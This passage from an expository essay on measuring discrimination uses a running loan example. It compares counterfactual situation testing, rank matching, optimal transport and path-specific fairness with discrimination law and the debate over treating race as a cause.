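Alvarez and Ruggieri first tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The bank approves an applicant if salary plus five times the account balance exceeds 225,000. The simulation lowers women's salaries and balances. In the first version of the study, the bank refused 60.9% of the women and 39.2% of the men. When they replaced each woman with her modelled male counterpart, the refusal rate for that group fell to 38.7%.

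For the second experiment they took the law school data that Kusner and colleagues had used and invented an admissions rule:

0.6 × grade average + 0.4 × exam score > 20.8.

The cut-off is based on the entry requirements of Yale Law School, and the rule admits only 505 of 21,790 applicants. The grade average goes up to 4 and the exam score up to 48, so the exam matters far more despite the weights. The table gives the number of people flagged at k = 15, with statistically significant cases in brackets. The last row gives the number of people the rule refused but would have accepted with their modelled covariates.

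| Method | Women, loans | Non-white applicants, law school | Women, law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (272) | 256 (244) | 78 (43) |
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 (44) | 33 (28) | 77 (57) |
| Modelled counterfactual alone | 376 | 231 | 56 |

The two methods produce such similar results for women at law school because the fitted model gives sex little influence on grades or exam scores. A woman's modelled covariates are therefore close to her actual ones, and both methods compare her with largely the same men. If we count only significant cases, ordinary situation testing flags more women.

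### Are the extra cases correct?

Flagging more people is an improvement only if the additional cases are right. Alvarez and Ruggieri do not report how many are, but their simulation allows a partial check. The bank's rule does not use sex, so a woman and a man with the same salary and balance always get the same decision, and a perfect all-else-equal comparison would flag nobody. The 55 cases from ordinary situation testing all come from imperfect matches, in which the men earned about 1,800 more than the women on average. The same method also classified 45 women as favoured by the bank, although being a woman can only hurt in this simulation. The comparison of 288 with 55 therefore does not show that one method is better, because the two methods test for different things.

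The law school rule also ignores race and sex, so the 33 and 77 cases in that experiment are matching errors too. For women, counterfactual situation testing flags about as many people as ordinary situation testing wrongly flags.

The modelled counterfactual itself is a fairer benchmark. According to the model, the bank refused 376 women whom it would have approved as men. We can work out from the published counts and averages that the 288 flagged women include 244 of these 376. The method misses the other 132 and flags 44 women whose decision would have been the same either way.

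All 44 of those women had received their loans. Alvarez and Ruggieri calculate a score for every woman, whether or not the bank approved her, and these women scored above zero because the bank had refused some similar women and approved all the matched men. A high score may be evidence of how the bank treats women near the cut-off, but it is odd to count an approved applicant as a victim of the bank's decision.

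### Counterfactually fair but flagged

A rule can also be flagged when it would have refused the woman even as a man. Take a woman at Ana's first bank who earns 34. As a man she would earn 39, and the bank would refuse her either way, so the rule is counterfactually fair to her. But if five of the 15 men nearest to a salary of 39 earn 40 or more, and the bank refused all 15 women near her, the score is 1 − 10/15 = 0.33. The lower limit of the interval is 0.13, so the case is statistically significant.

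Alvarez and Ruggieri regard such borderline cases as an advantage. A woman's modelled male counterpart might have been refused only narrowly, and a court wants to know whether that single comparison is representative. Their argument makes sense for loan officers, whose decisions vary and cannot be rerun. If several officers approved men like the modelled one, his refusal would look uncertain.

Combining the two methods makes less sense for a fixed program. An auditor can run the program on the modelled covariates to see what it would decide, and adding the neighbours can only make that answer less accurate. In one of the simulated cases, the program approved the modelled man but had refused all 15 of the real men nearest to him. Those men differed from him in salary or balance, so their refusals are not evidence that the program would have refused him.

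Increasing k does not help with this problem. At k = 250 the method flags 534 women in the loan simulation. If k were large enough to include everybody, every woman's score would be the gap between the groups' overall refusal rates, about 22 percentage points.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

The interval measures only how much the refusal rates might vary by chance, and it is unreliable for small groups. In one simulated case, the bank refused all 16 people in the woman's group, which included her, and none of the 16 in the men's group, which included her modelled counterpart. The formula then gives an interval from 1 to 1, as if there were no uncertainty. But if the 16 men were a random sample, seeing no refusals among them would not be very surprising even if their true refusal rate were as high as 17%. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods for small samples, and a court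 should prefer them.

More seriously, the interval treats the modelled covariates as known. Suppose one expert believes that being a woman lowers Ana's salary by 5, and another believes the effect is only 1. The first expert compares her with men who earn about 43, all of whom the bank approved, and reports a score of 1 with an interval from 1 to 1. The second compares her with men who earn about 39, all of whom the bank refused, and reports a score of 0 with an interval from 0 to 0. Both experts appear certain, and collecting more records at the same salaries would not reduce their disagreement.

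The loan simulation has a problem of this kind even though Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote its equations. The simulation subtracts a different random amount from each woman's salary, averaging 15,000 with a standard deviation of about 4,700, but their model assumes additive noise and so adds the same amount back to every woman's salary. In their main example, a woman who earns 35,000 becomes a man who earns 50,796, although simulated men earn only multiples of 10,000. The figure of 376 is therefore an estimate, and some of those women would have been refused as men under the true equations.

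Alvarez and Ruggieri treat the causal model as a view of the situation that the people involved have agreed on, and consider it secondary whether that view is correct. This seems workable for a regulator who consults widely before auditing a lender, but a complainant and her bank have strong reasons to disagree about how sex affects salaries. Alvarez and Ruggieri also concede that testing for indirect discrimination in a setting known to be biased "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". If, in the model, being a woman lowers income, and the bank bases its lending on income, many women will be flagged. They answer that a flag is only preliminary evidence, and that the bank can still justify its use of income. That defence is reasonable, but much of the evidence against the bank still comes from the model's assumptions.

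### Race and sex together

Some complainants belong to two protected groups. Alvarez and Ruggieri distinguish multiple discrimination, where a non-white woman is discriminated against both as a woman and as a non-white person, from intersectional discrimination, where she is discriminated against as a non-white woman. They say that EU law recognises only multiple discrimination. They test for multiple discrimination by running the method once for race and once for sex, and requiring a positive score on both. They test for intersectional discrimination by running the method once, using a single attribute for being a non-white woman.

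On the law school data with k = 15, they found 8 cases of multiple discrimination and 130 of intersectional discrimination. They take this as support for legal scholars, such as Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argue that the law overlooks people at the intersection of two groups.

The gap looks less impressive once we know why the separate tests failed. For the women flagged only by the intersectional test, these were the average refusal rates:

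| Attribute tested | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Being a non-white woman | 93% | 1% |

On average there was a large difference by race and hardly any by sex. Most of these women could probably have complained of race discrimination alone. They failed the test for multiple discrimination because it also requires separate proof of sex discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri recognise that race dominates here, and note that lawyers advise clients to focus on the dominant attribute for this reason.

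The intersectional test is also close to a race test in this dataset. It compares non-white women with everyone else, about 92% of whom are white. The counterfactual is unclear for an individual, too, because a non-white woman could instead be a white woman, a white man or a non-white man, and these are three different comparisons. Crenshaw is concerned with women who have no adequate claim on race alone or on sex alone, and we can't tell from the figure of 130 how many such women there are.

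### Matching by rank

All of this requires a causal model with equations. Another way to find Ana's counterpart is to look at her position among women and take the man in the same position among men. As a formula,

x′ = F₀⁻¹(F₁(x)),

where F₁(x) is the share of women who earn x or less, and F₀⁻¹ turns a share into the salary that marks it among men.

Suppose, as before, that U has mean 0 and standard deviation 4 in both groups, so women earn 35 on average and men 40. Ana's salary of 38 puts her at about the 77th percentile of women. The man at that percentile earns 43, the same answer as the equation gives.

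Now suppose the women who apply have a U that is 2 higher on average, perhaps because women with poorer prospects are less willing to apply. These women earn 37 on average. Ana is now at only the 60th percentile among them, and the man at the 60th percentile earns 41. The equation still gives 43, because neither Ana's U nor the effect of sex has changed. Rank matching underestimates the effect of sex here because the women's stronger qualifications offset part of it in the comparison between groups.

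The bank would approve a man who earned either 41 or 43, so the discrepancy doesn't matter for Ana. It would matter for a woman who earns 36. By the equation she would earn 41 as a man and get the loan, but by rank she would earn 39 and be refused. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) requires people to keep their rank for counterfactuals to be consistent, but this is their rank in the modelled world, which may differ from their rank among the people who happened to apply.

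### Optimal transport

With several covariates there is no single ranking, so researchers often use optimal transport instead. A transport map assigns each woman covariates from the men's group so that the women as a whole end up with the same distribution of covariates as the men. The optimal map is usually the one with the smallest average squared distance between the women's original covariates and their assigned ones.

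With one covariate, optimal transport gives the same pairs as rank matching. It minimises the total squared distance over all pairs, so it doesn't always pair a woman with the man whose earnings are closest to hers. For example, if Ana earns 38, two other women earn 33 and 35, and three men earn 38, 40 and 43, pairing Ana with the man who earns 38 leaves the other two women with much better-paid men, and the squared differences add up to at least 113. Pairing everyone by rank matches Ana with the man who earns 43 and gives three differences of 5, for a total of 75.

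In *FlipTest* (2019), Black, Yeom and Fredrikson use such a map to test classifiers without access to their internal workings. They look for people whose decision changes when the map moves them to the other group. They apply the test to predictive policing and hiring, and compare it with interventions in the causal model that Kusner and colleagues had published.

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) developed the theory behind this approach in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*. They propose transport maps as substitutes when the causal model is unknown. One advantage is that the counterparts are realistic. If we change only a man's sex and leave his body as it is, we may get a woman who is 190 cm tall and weighs 85 kg, whereas a transport map gives his counterpart a build that is plausible for a woman.

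But many other maps fit the two groups equally well. For example, we could pair the best-paid women with the worst-paid men, and so on down the scale. With the original distributions, Ana's counterpart would then earn 37 and the bank would refuse him. This map seems perverse, but the two distributions can't rule it out, because it turns the women's distribution into the men's as exactly as rank matching does.

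Checking the resulting predictions for demographic parity reveals nothing about whether the matched pairs are sensible. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that a model satisfies parity if it gives the same prediction to everyone and their counterpart, whichever transport map is used to pair them. They also prove the converse, that every model that satisfies parity corresponds to some transport map.

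Kim and colleagues therefore choose a map based on the model it produces. They recommend optimal transport because it keeps counterparts close together, which makes them more likely to share a subgroup, such as married people. On a Dutch dataset, their model's average predictions for married women and married men differed by 0.152, compared with 0.164 to 0.187 for three other methods at the same overall level of fairness. They also tried favouring pairs with the same recorded outcome, which raised accuracy on the Adult data from 80.6% to 81.0% in one comparison. These are good reasons to choose a map for training a model, but they don't show what would have happened to a particular woman.

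### When transport gives the structural answer

De Lara and colleagues show that optimal transport reproduces the counterfactuals of some causal models, including common linear models with additive noise. In the simplest case, sex changes everyone's covariates by the same amount and U has the same distribution in both groups. Adding that amount back to each woman's covariates then turns the women's distribution into the men's. Every map between the groups has the same average displacement, the difference between the group means. The average squared displacement is the square of that average plus the variance of the displacements. It is therefore smallest when everyone moves by the same amount, so the optimal map gives the same counterfactuals as the causal model.

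This is why both give Ana 43 in the original example. They disagree when the women's U is higher by 2, because a shift of 5 would then overshoot the men's distribution. Kim and colleagues prove a somewhat more general result for linear models with normally distributed noise. The noise may be more spread out in one group, provided the spread of every covariate changes by the same factor. Ana's counterfactual is then as many standard deviations from the men's mean as she is from the women's.

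When sex changes how covariates relate to each other, the agreement can break down. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, compare three ways of extending rank matching to several covariates, which coincide for one covariate but usually differ for more. To see how, suppose that salary and savings are unrelated among women but have a correlation of 0.6 among men, and that both are normally distributed. A woman's salary is one standard deviation above the women's average, and her savings are average. Optimal transport gives one answer, and matching ranks one covariate at a time gives two more, depending on the order. The table shows how far her male counterpart is above the men's averages, in standard deviations:

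| Map | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Ranks, salary first | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Ranks, savings first | 0.80 | 0.00 |

All three maps turn the women's distribution into the men's. But a bank that required savings at least half a standard deviation above the men's average would lend only to the second man. The right comparator may be the second man if salary influences savings, or the third if savings influence salary, for example by paying for training. The analyst needs to know the causal order to choose between them.

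Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, use ranks within a causal model in this way to adjust data before training a predictor. They acknowledge that no experiment can verify the counterfactual model, but prove that certain forms of group fairness hold even if it is wrong. A bank's overall approval rates can therefore remain fair in these ways despite a modelling mistake, but the mistake could still give Ana a bad comparator.

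Matching ranks in causal order requires fewer assumptions about the equations than we made in Ana's example. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* that this method recovers the counterfactual if each variable strictly increases with a single noise term of its own. The noise doesn't have to be additive. Suppose women earn 35 + U/2 and men earn 40 + U. If Ana earns 38, her U is 6, and she would earn 46 as a man. Rank matching also gives 46, while adding the average gap of 5 to her salary would give 43. To estimate the ranks from records, we still need U to have the same distribution in both groups.

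Zhang and colleagues developed the method for decisions that a program makes repeatedly. A 12-week trial for patients at risk of misusing opioids motivated their work. Each week, a program chose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. Earlier research suggested that Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, so the program might underestimate how much help they need. To construct a patient's counterfactual pain score for a given week, the researchers find the patient's rank among members of the same group with the same previous score and type of call. They then take the score at that rank among people in the other group who had the same type of call and whose previous score equals the patient's previous counterfactual score. An error in the first week's counterfactual score can therefore affect every later one.

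Generali Lince and colleagues also use ranks, but to correct predictions. They rank a student's predicted grade among students of the same gender and ability, and average the predicted grades at that rank across the genders. If the predicted grade at the 70th percentile is 62 for women and 68 for men, and the groups are equally large, a woman at that percentile gets 65. This makes the predictions fair under their definition, but 65 is not an estimate of the grade she would have got as a man. The correction also needs a lot of data, because it sorts people into narrow bands of ability. Halving their bound on the remaining unfairness takes roughly eight times as many records.

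Optimal transport has a further problem when an attribute has more than two values, as race usually does. Mapping a person's covariates to a second racial group and then to a third should give the same result as mapping them directly to the third. Matching ranks on a single covariate passes this test. With several covariates, optimal transport can fail it, and *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) concludes that this rules it out as a model of counterfactuals in such cases. The maps that pass correspond to causal models in which a person's covariates and group together determine their background factors exactly.

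## Which traits should stay fixed when the attribute changes

Ana's first bank passes the matching test but fails the causal model's test, because matching compares her with men who earn 38 and the causal model compares her with a man who earns 43. The results differ even if everybody accepts the equation for salaries.

Matching can also indicate discrimination when the counterfactual model does not. Suppose the bank switches to the corrected rule, under which X + 5A must be at least 40, so men need a salary of 40 and women need 35. This counterfactually fair rule gives Ana her loan, but not Ben, a man who earns 38. The bank approved all the women who earn 38, so matching Ben with them indicates that the bank favours women. Under the model, Ben was not discriminated against, because as a woman he would have earned 33 and the bank would still have refused him.

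A bank that prefers better-paid applicants can pass both tests only by approving everybody or nobody. The first test requires it to treat women and men with the same salary alike, and the second requires it to treat a woman like a man who earns 5 more. Together, they require it to treat a salary of 38 like one of 43, 43 like 48, and so on.

Kusner and colleagues explain the general reason in a supplement to their paper, using the equation X = A + U. People who share a value x but differ in A must also differ in U, which is x − a for one person and x − a′ for the other. Take the predictor Ŷ = λU, which is counterfactually fair because changing someone's attribute leaves their U alone. Among people with the same x, its predictions still differ between the groups by

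λ(x − a) − λ(x − a′) = λ(a′ − a).

In Ana's example, a woman with a salary of 38 has a U of 3, and a man with the same salary has a U of −2. According to the model, she has more training, experience or luck than he does.

### Direct and total effects

An all-else-equal comparison measures the direct effect of sex on the decision. An adjusted comparison, which also changes the covariates that depend on sex, measures the total effect, including any effect through salary.

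Let X(a) be the salary a person would have with attribute a, and Y(a, x) the bank's decision about her with attribute a and salary x. For a woman,

direct effect = Y(1, X(1)) − Y(0, X(1)),

indirect effect = Y(0, X(1)) − Y(0, X(0)),

and the two add up to the total effect, Y(1, X(1)) − Y(0, X(0)). Ana's results under the two rules are:

| Rule | Woman earning 38 | Man earning 38 | Man earning 43 | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
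|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X at least 40 | refused | refused | approved | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| X + 5A at least 40 | approved | refused | approved | +1 | −1 | 0 |

We can imagine changing Ana's sex while holding her salary at 38, much as researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. This comparison shows how the bank responds to sex, but not what Ana's life would have been like as a man. Loftus and colleagues object to comparisons at a fixed X because nobody's X would stay the same if their attribute changed. That is true if we change only Ana's sex, but here we also hold her salary fixed.

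Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, interpret the appeals court's test in Carson's case as a direct effect. They take "everything else" to include a woman's actual job characteristics, even if her sex influenced them. This is a natural reading of the words, but the outcome of Carson's case did not depend on a trait that her race had influenced.

The two effects are not always easy to separate. Suppose another bank requires a salary of 45 from women and 40 from men. Ana, who earns 38, would fail both requirements. She would fail the women's requirement even with the salary of 43 she would have as a man. She would get the loan only if both her salary and the requirement changed. The formulas attribute the whole loss to her salary, because they hold it at 38 when they change her sex. If they held it at 43, they would attribute the whole loss to the bank's double standard.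 Matching would detect discrimination against women who earn between 40 and 45, but not against Ana.

### How the effects fit the law

Direct effects correspond fairly closely to direct discrimination. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* explains that the legal definition compares people in a "comparable situation". The bank will say this means people with equal salaries.

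Total effects fit indirect discrimination less well. *Fair Enough?* (2023) describes indirect discrimination as a decision that depends on a protected attribute through other variables, such as income. This resembles the indirect effect in the table, whereas the total effect also includes any direct effect. However, section 19 of the *Equality Act* does not require a claimant to show why women earn less. A threshold of 40 could put women at a particular disadvantage even if sex did not cause the salary gap.

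Whether discrimination is classified as direct or indirect can decide a case. According to *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023), direct discrimination is difficult to justify in EU law, while a necessary and appropriate aim can justify indirect discrimination. The party that claims a justification has to prove it.

Ana's proposed remedy also creates a legal problem. *Fair Enough?* points out that one way to avoid indirect discrimination is to give the disadvantaged group more favourable conditions, but that such dual standards are, by definition, direct discrimination. Ben could correctly complain that the bank would have lent to him on the same salary if he were a woman.

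Economists face a similar difficulty. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) say that economics tends to measure only the direct effects of group membership. If police discrimination leaves one racial group with more criminal records, an employer's race-neutral rule about records can harm equally qualified applicants from that group. They call such indirect effects systemic discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) discusses their example of a two-stage hiring process that treats women and men equally at the second stage. To remove discrimination from the whole process, the employer would have to discriminate at that stage against men, who would then be in the same position as Ben.

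### Adjusting for a trait excuses differences in it

An analyst who matches on a trait treats differences in that trait as an acceptable reason for different decisions. If the trait is not an acceptable reason, the analysis will understate discrimination. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates disparate impact with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited how many black employees were eligible. In 1971, the US Supreme Court held the requirement illegal, regardless of the company's motive, because it had little relation to job performance.

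Suppose that 60% of white employees and 20% of black employees had diplomas, and that the company promoted half of those with a diploma and nobody else. It would then promote 30% of white employees and 10% of black employees. But an analyst who matched employees on whether they had a diploma would find no racial difference in promotion rates, because the analyst would be taking for granted the requirement that the employees are challenging.

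Included-variable bias can also hide intentional discrimination. In redlining, lenders denied mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. Jung and colleagues note that an analysis controlling for neighbourhood would show no racial discrimination, even though lenders were using neighbourhood to discriminate. Leaving neighbourhood out could make an analysis show discrimination where there was none, if neighbourhood also contained legitimate information about risk.

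As a middle way, Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for the risk that the decision is supposed to address. They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. First they used all the recorded traits, including race, to estimate μ, the probability that a search would find a weapon. Then they fitted the model

log odds of a search = θ + g(μ),

where θ depends on the pedestrian's race and is zero for white people, and g is a flexible function of risk. A positive θ means that police search a group more often than white people who are equally likely to carry a weapon. They found such disparities for black and Hispanic pedestrians, and the disparities were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every covariate. The choice of covariates may also help explain why Khademi and colleagues found no clear racial bias in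 New York arrests when Kusner and colleagues did.

With this method, a trait excuses a difference in treatment only as far as it predicts risk, so a diploma unrelated to performance would excuse very little. Using the method is still a moral choice, because it means accepting differences in risk whatever their origin. If Ana's salary makes her more likely to default, adjusting for risk would excuse the lender's refusal even if her employer had underpaid her because she is a woman. The method can also miss direct discrimination when race is used to estimate risk. An officer who searched black pedestrians more often only because race predicted weapons would seem to treat equal risks equally, even though he was treating people differently because of their race. Jung and colleagues designed the test for disparate impact, and it would be a poor test of disparate treatment.

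### Blocking some routes and allowing others

Path-specific fairness lets an analyst hold some traits fixed and change others. The analyst identifies the routes by which the attribute affects the decision and judges which are unfair. The decision is fair if it would have been the same had the attribute changed only along the unfair routes. If every route is unfair, this definition is the same as counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains. If only the direct route is unfair, the test is an all-else-equal comparison.

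Suppose the salary gap of 5 has two causes. Women work shorter hours, which lowers their salaries by 4, and employers pay them less for the same work, which lowers their salaries by 1. If we accept the effect of hours but not the unequal pay, Ana's male counterpart earns 39 and the bank refuses him. If instead hours account for 2 and unequal pay for 3, he earns 41 and gets the loan. So Ana's case depends on how much of the gap comes from each cause.

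Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of which routes are unfair a "domain specific issue". In their example, an employer may reasonably use a fitness test for construction work but not for accounting, even though sex affects the results either way. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise leaves the choice to ethical standards and context.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes two starting points for this choice. A sceptic suspects every route from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving" variable, a trait whose dependence on the attribute we accept. A benevolent observer accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name, that should not affect the decision. If nobody has yet classified salary, the sceptic would suspect Ana's refusal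 and the bank would have to argue first, while the benevolent observer would accept the refusal and Ana would have to argue first.

Fair and unfair influences can also mix in a single trait. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, show how to separate them in a linear model. An invented hiring process with the same structure has these equations:

reference = 10 − 2A + noise,

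seniority = 5 − A + 0.5 × reference + noise,

score = reference + 2 × seniority − A.

Former managers unfairly take 2 points off women's references, and the employer takes another point off their final scores. Women are also less senior, partly because of career breaks, which we assume are an acceptable influence, and partly because their worse references slowed their promotion. The total effect on a woman's score is −7. The career breaks account for −2 of this, and the unfair routes for the other −5:

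−1 − 2 × (1 + 2 × 0.5) = −5.

The correction therefore adds 5 points to each woman's score. Chiappa and Gillam get the same result by inferring the noise terms for each person, removing the unfair deductions and recalculating the traits that depend on them. A woman with an unusually good reference keeps the benefit of it.

Nabi and Shpitser's approach keeps the average unfair effect within chosen limits. Chiappa and Gillam object that it then predicts by averaging over the traits on the unfair routes, which discards the information they carry about the individual. This is a serious drawback for a complainant, who wants a decision about her own reference and seniority. Correcting her traits avoids this loss but requires a model of how they arose.

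Researchers who agree on the causal graph may still disagree about what is fair. Chiappa and Gillam say it is not unfair for sex to affect Berkeley admissions through choice of department. Kusner and colleagues also accept this effect if the applicant controls the choice. A year later, the same four researchers, writing as Loftus and colleagues, called this "a judgement call" and stressed the social pressures on women's choices.

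### Leavitt's family of race effects

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that researchers often treat the all-else-equal comparison as a requirement of sound method, when it is really a choice about what to measure. In the studies Leavitt considers, decision-makers respond to people or files that differ in race, z, and in other traits, v. Let yᵢ(z, v) be the response of decision-maker i. The all-else-equal effect is

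(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ [yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v)] ρ(v),

where N is the number of responses and ρ gives the other traits the same weights for both races. The within-race effect is

(1/N) Σᵢ [Σᵥ yᵢ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σᵥ yᵢ(0, v) q₀(v)],

where q₁ and q₀ give the traits different weights for each race, for example according to how common they are in each group. Between these extremes are mixed effects, which hold some traits fixed and let others vary. A study of police violence might hold fixed whether a civilian carried a weapon and let dress and neighbourhood vary with race. If an experiment assigns every combination of race and traits at random, researchers can estimate all these effects from the same data by changing the weights.

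Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing a campaign experiment by Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the United States listened to a speech by a fictional politician, either a white man named Josh Martin or a Latino man named Josué Martínez. The speech was entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, with either an American or a native accent. These were the average ratings for the Spanish versions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

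| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Leavitt took the weights from candidates for the US House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Among them, 96% of the Anglo candidates had an American accent and 83% of the Hispanic candidates had a native one. With these weights, the average rating is about 0.60 for Hispanic candidates and 0.50 for Anglo candidates, so the within-race effect is 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). With the same mix of accents for both groups, the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03). Leavitt concludes that voters prefer candidates of their own ethnicity (coethnic preference) by the first measure but not by the second.

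The ratings suggest that listeners had a narrower preference, for a native accent, and that it was just as strong when the candidate was Anglo. This counts as coethnic preference only if a native accent is part of being a Hispanic candidate, as people who regard ethnicity as a social construct might say. The lack of an all-else-equal preference also applies only to the Spanish speeches, because the two estimates leave out the English ones. When the candidate spoke only English, listeners who perceived him as Hispanic because of his name and description rated him 0.14 higher, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20.

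The within-race effect does not answer Ana's question either. At her first bank, with the distribution of salaries assumed earlier, about 11% of women and 50% of men earn at least 40. If we weight salaries by how common they are in each group, the equivalent effect of sex is −39 percentage points, which is the gap in approval rates. This gap would include any salary difference between the groups, whether or not sex caused it, and calculating it does not use Ana's own U. Letting traits vary with the group is therefore not the same as working out how one person's traits would have changed.

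### Who should answer for Ana's lower salary?

The bank's strongest argument is that it did not set Ana's salary and that she would have to repay the loan from the 38 she actually earns. If her employer underpaid her, she may have a claim against the employer. Under an all-else-equal comparison, the bank is responsible only for how it responded to her sex. The comparison also protects Ben, who did not set women's salaries either, from having to earn more than a woman to get the same loan.

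Ana can reply that earning the same salary does not make Ben comparable to her. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed counterfactual situation testing for this reason, and call the comparison at equal salaries "idealized". If lenders are allowed to rely on salaries that discrimination has lowered, a woman can also be denied a loan because an employer discriminated against her. In the published version of their work, Bohren and colleagues report a field experiment showing how racial discrimination can similarly accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

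Evidence could settle part of this dispute. Pay records might show how much of the salary gap remains between women and men who do the same work for the same hours. Loan records might show whether people who earn 38 default more often than people who earn 43, and male and female testers with identical finances could check whether loan officers treat them differently. But records of decisions and traits are not always enough, even if everyone agrees which traits are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal structures can produce the same data even though only one contains an unacceptable route from the attribute to the decision. To tell them apart, an investigator would need other evidence of how the traits arose.

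Whether a bank should bear some of the cost of an employer's discrimination is a moral question that evidence cannot settle. The law partly settles it, since a bank must justify a threshold that puts women at a particular disadvantage. Other questions are partly factual and partly moral. A survey could establish how many women work shorter hours because they cannot find childcare, but people who accept its findings could still disagree about whether a lender should treat those hours as the women's own choice.

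## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

We compare Ana with a man, whether he earns 38 or 43, to find out how her sex affected the bank's decision. Some statisticians, legal scholars and philosophers think this cannot work, because they deny that sex or race is a cause in the sense both methods require.

Several papers discuss a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to press charges. Suppose the file shows that Daniel is Black, that he has no earlier arrests, and that the police arrested him in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood in Brooklyn. The prosecutor charges him, and Daniel asks whether he would have been charged if he were white.

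### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that race could not be a cause, because nobody could change a person's race. He accepted as causes only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment. A patient is the same patient whether or not she takes a drug, so we can ask how the drug affected her. But Holland would say that a person whose race changed would "no longer be the same unit". On this view, we can report that prosecutors charge Black arrestees more often than white ones, but not that Daniel's race caused the charge.

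Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains that timing is another difficulty. Daniel has been Black since birth, so his schooling, address and police record all come after the supposed treatment, and holding them fixed removes part of the effect of race. We also can't imagine his race changing when the prosecutor opens the file without changing his past. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had become president that day. For that to happen, the election would also have to have gone differently.

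The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused defining an effect with measuring it. Clark and Madelyn Glymour also defended treating race and sex as causes in a 2014 commentary. On this view, defining an effect of race requires only imagining an intervention that changes the variable's value, even if nobody could carry it out. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, cite a comparison with smoking. Experimenters are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can still estimate the effects of smoking, even if a smoker would have been a very different person without the habit.

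This reply lets us keep asking the causal question, and Kohler-Hausmann agrees that practical obstacles to changing someone's race don't rule it out. But the reply leaves unclear what change we should imagine. We could imagine altering a foetus's genes and giving it a mother of another race, but, as Mossé and colleagues say, courts clearly don't have that in mind. Ana's equation is vague in the same way. In it, changing A from 1 to 0 adds 5 to her salary, but it doesn't specify whether A = 0 means that she has a different body or that her employers take her for a man.

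Kusner and colleagues regard the intervention as an idealisation, a shorthand for changing some particular aspect of race, such as how other people perceive it. The shorthand is harmless only if everyone knows which change it stands for. If only the bank perceives Ana as a man, she still earns 38, but if every employer has done so since she left school, she might earn 43. So a bank and a complainant could agree to imagine a change in perceived sex and still disagree about the comparator.

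### Changing what the prosecutor perceives

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin defined the treatment as perceived race. The prosecutor, not Daniel, receives this treatment, which is the belief that Daniel is Black or white. A researcher can vary this belief by changing a name or a photograph in the file. The treatment occurs when the prosecutor learns Daniel's race. Daniel's address and record come before that moment, so an analyst may match on them.

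The timing of the treatment also limits what an analyst may adjust for. The US Justice Department sued a North Carolina sheriff over his deputies' treatment of Hispanic drivers, and its expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected whether a stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. In 2015 the judge found this evidence unsatisfactory, partly because it did not control for factors such as the driver's manner towards the police. Kohler-Hausmann points out that such controls are a problem under Greiner and Rubin's approach, because they cover things that happen after the deputy has seen the driver. A rude deputy may provoke a rude reply, and a note about suspicious behaviour may be an excuse for a decision already made.

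The perception reply suits single decisions, such as whether to charge or hire someone, and it gives matching a clear meaning. When we compare Ana with men who earn 38, we ask how the bank would have reacted to her file if it had believed she was a man. But the reply leaves out what happened before the decision. Greiner and Rubin say their approach depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". If the police stop Black men more readily, Daniel might never have had a file if he were white, but under this approach that does not count against the prosecutor.

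It also does not support the figure of 43. To explain how sex shaped Ana's schooling and career, we would have to change many teachers' and employers' perceptions of her sex over many years. These changes would be many treatments at different dates rather than a single treatment, and each teacher or employer would have reacted to a person whom the earlier ones had already influenced.

### Race as a social position

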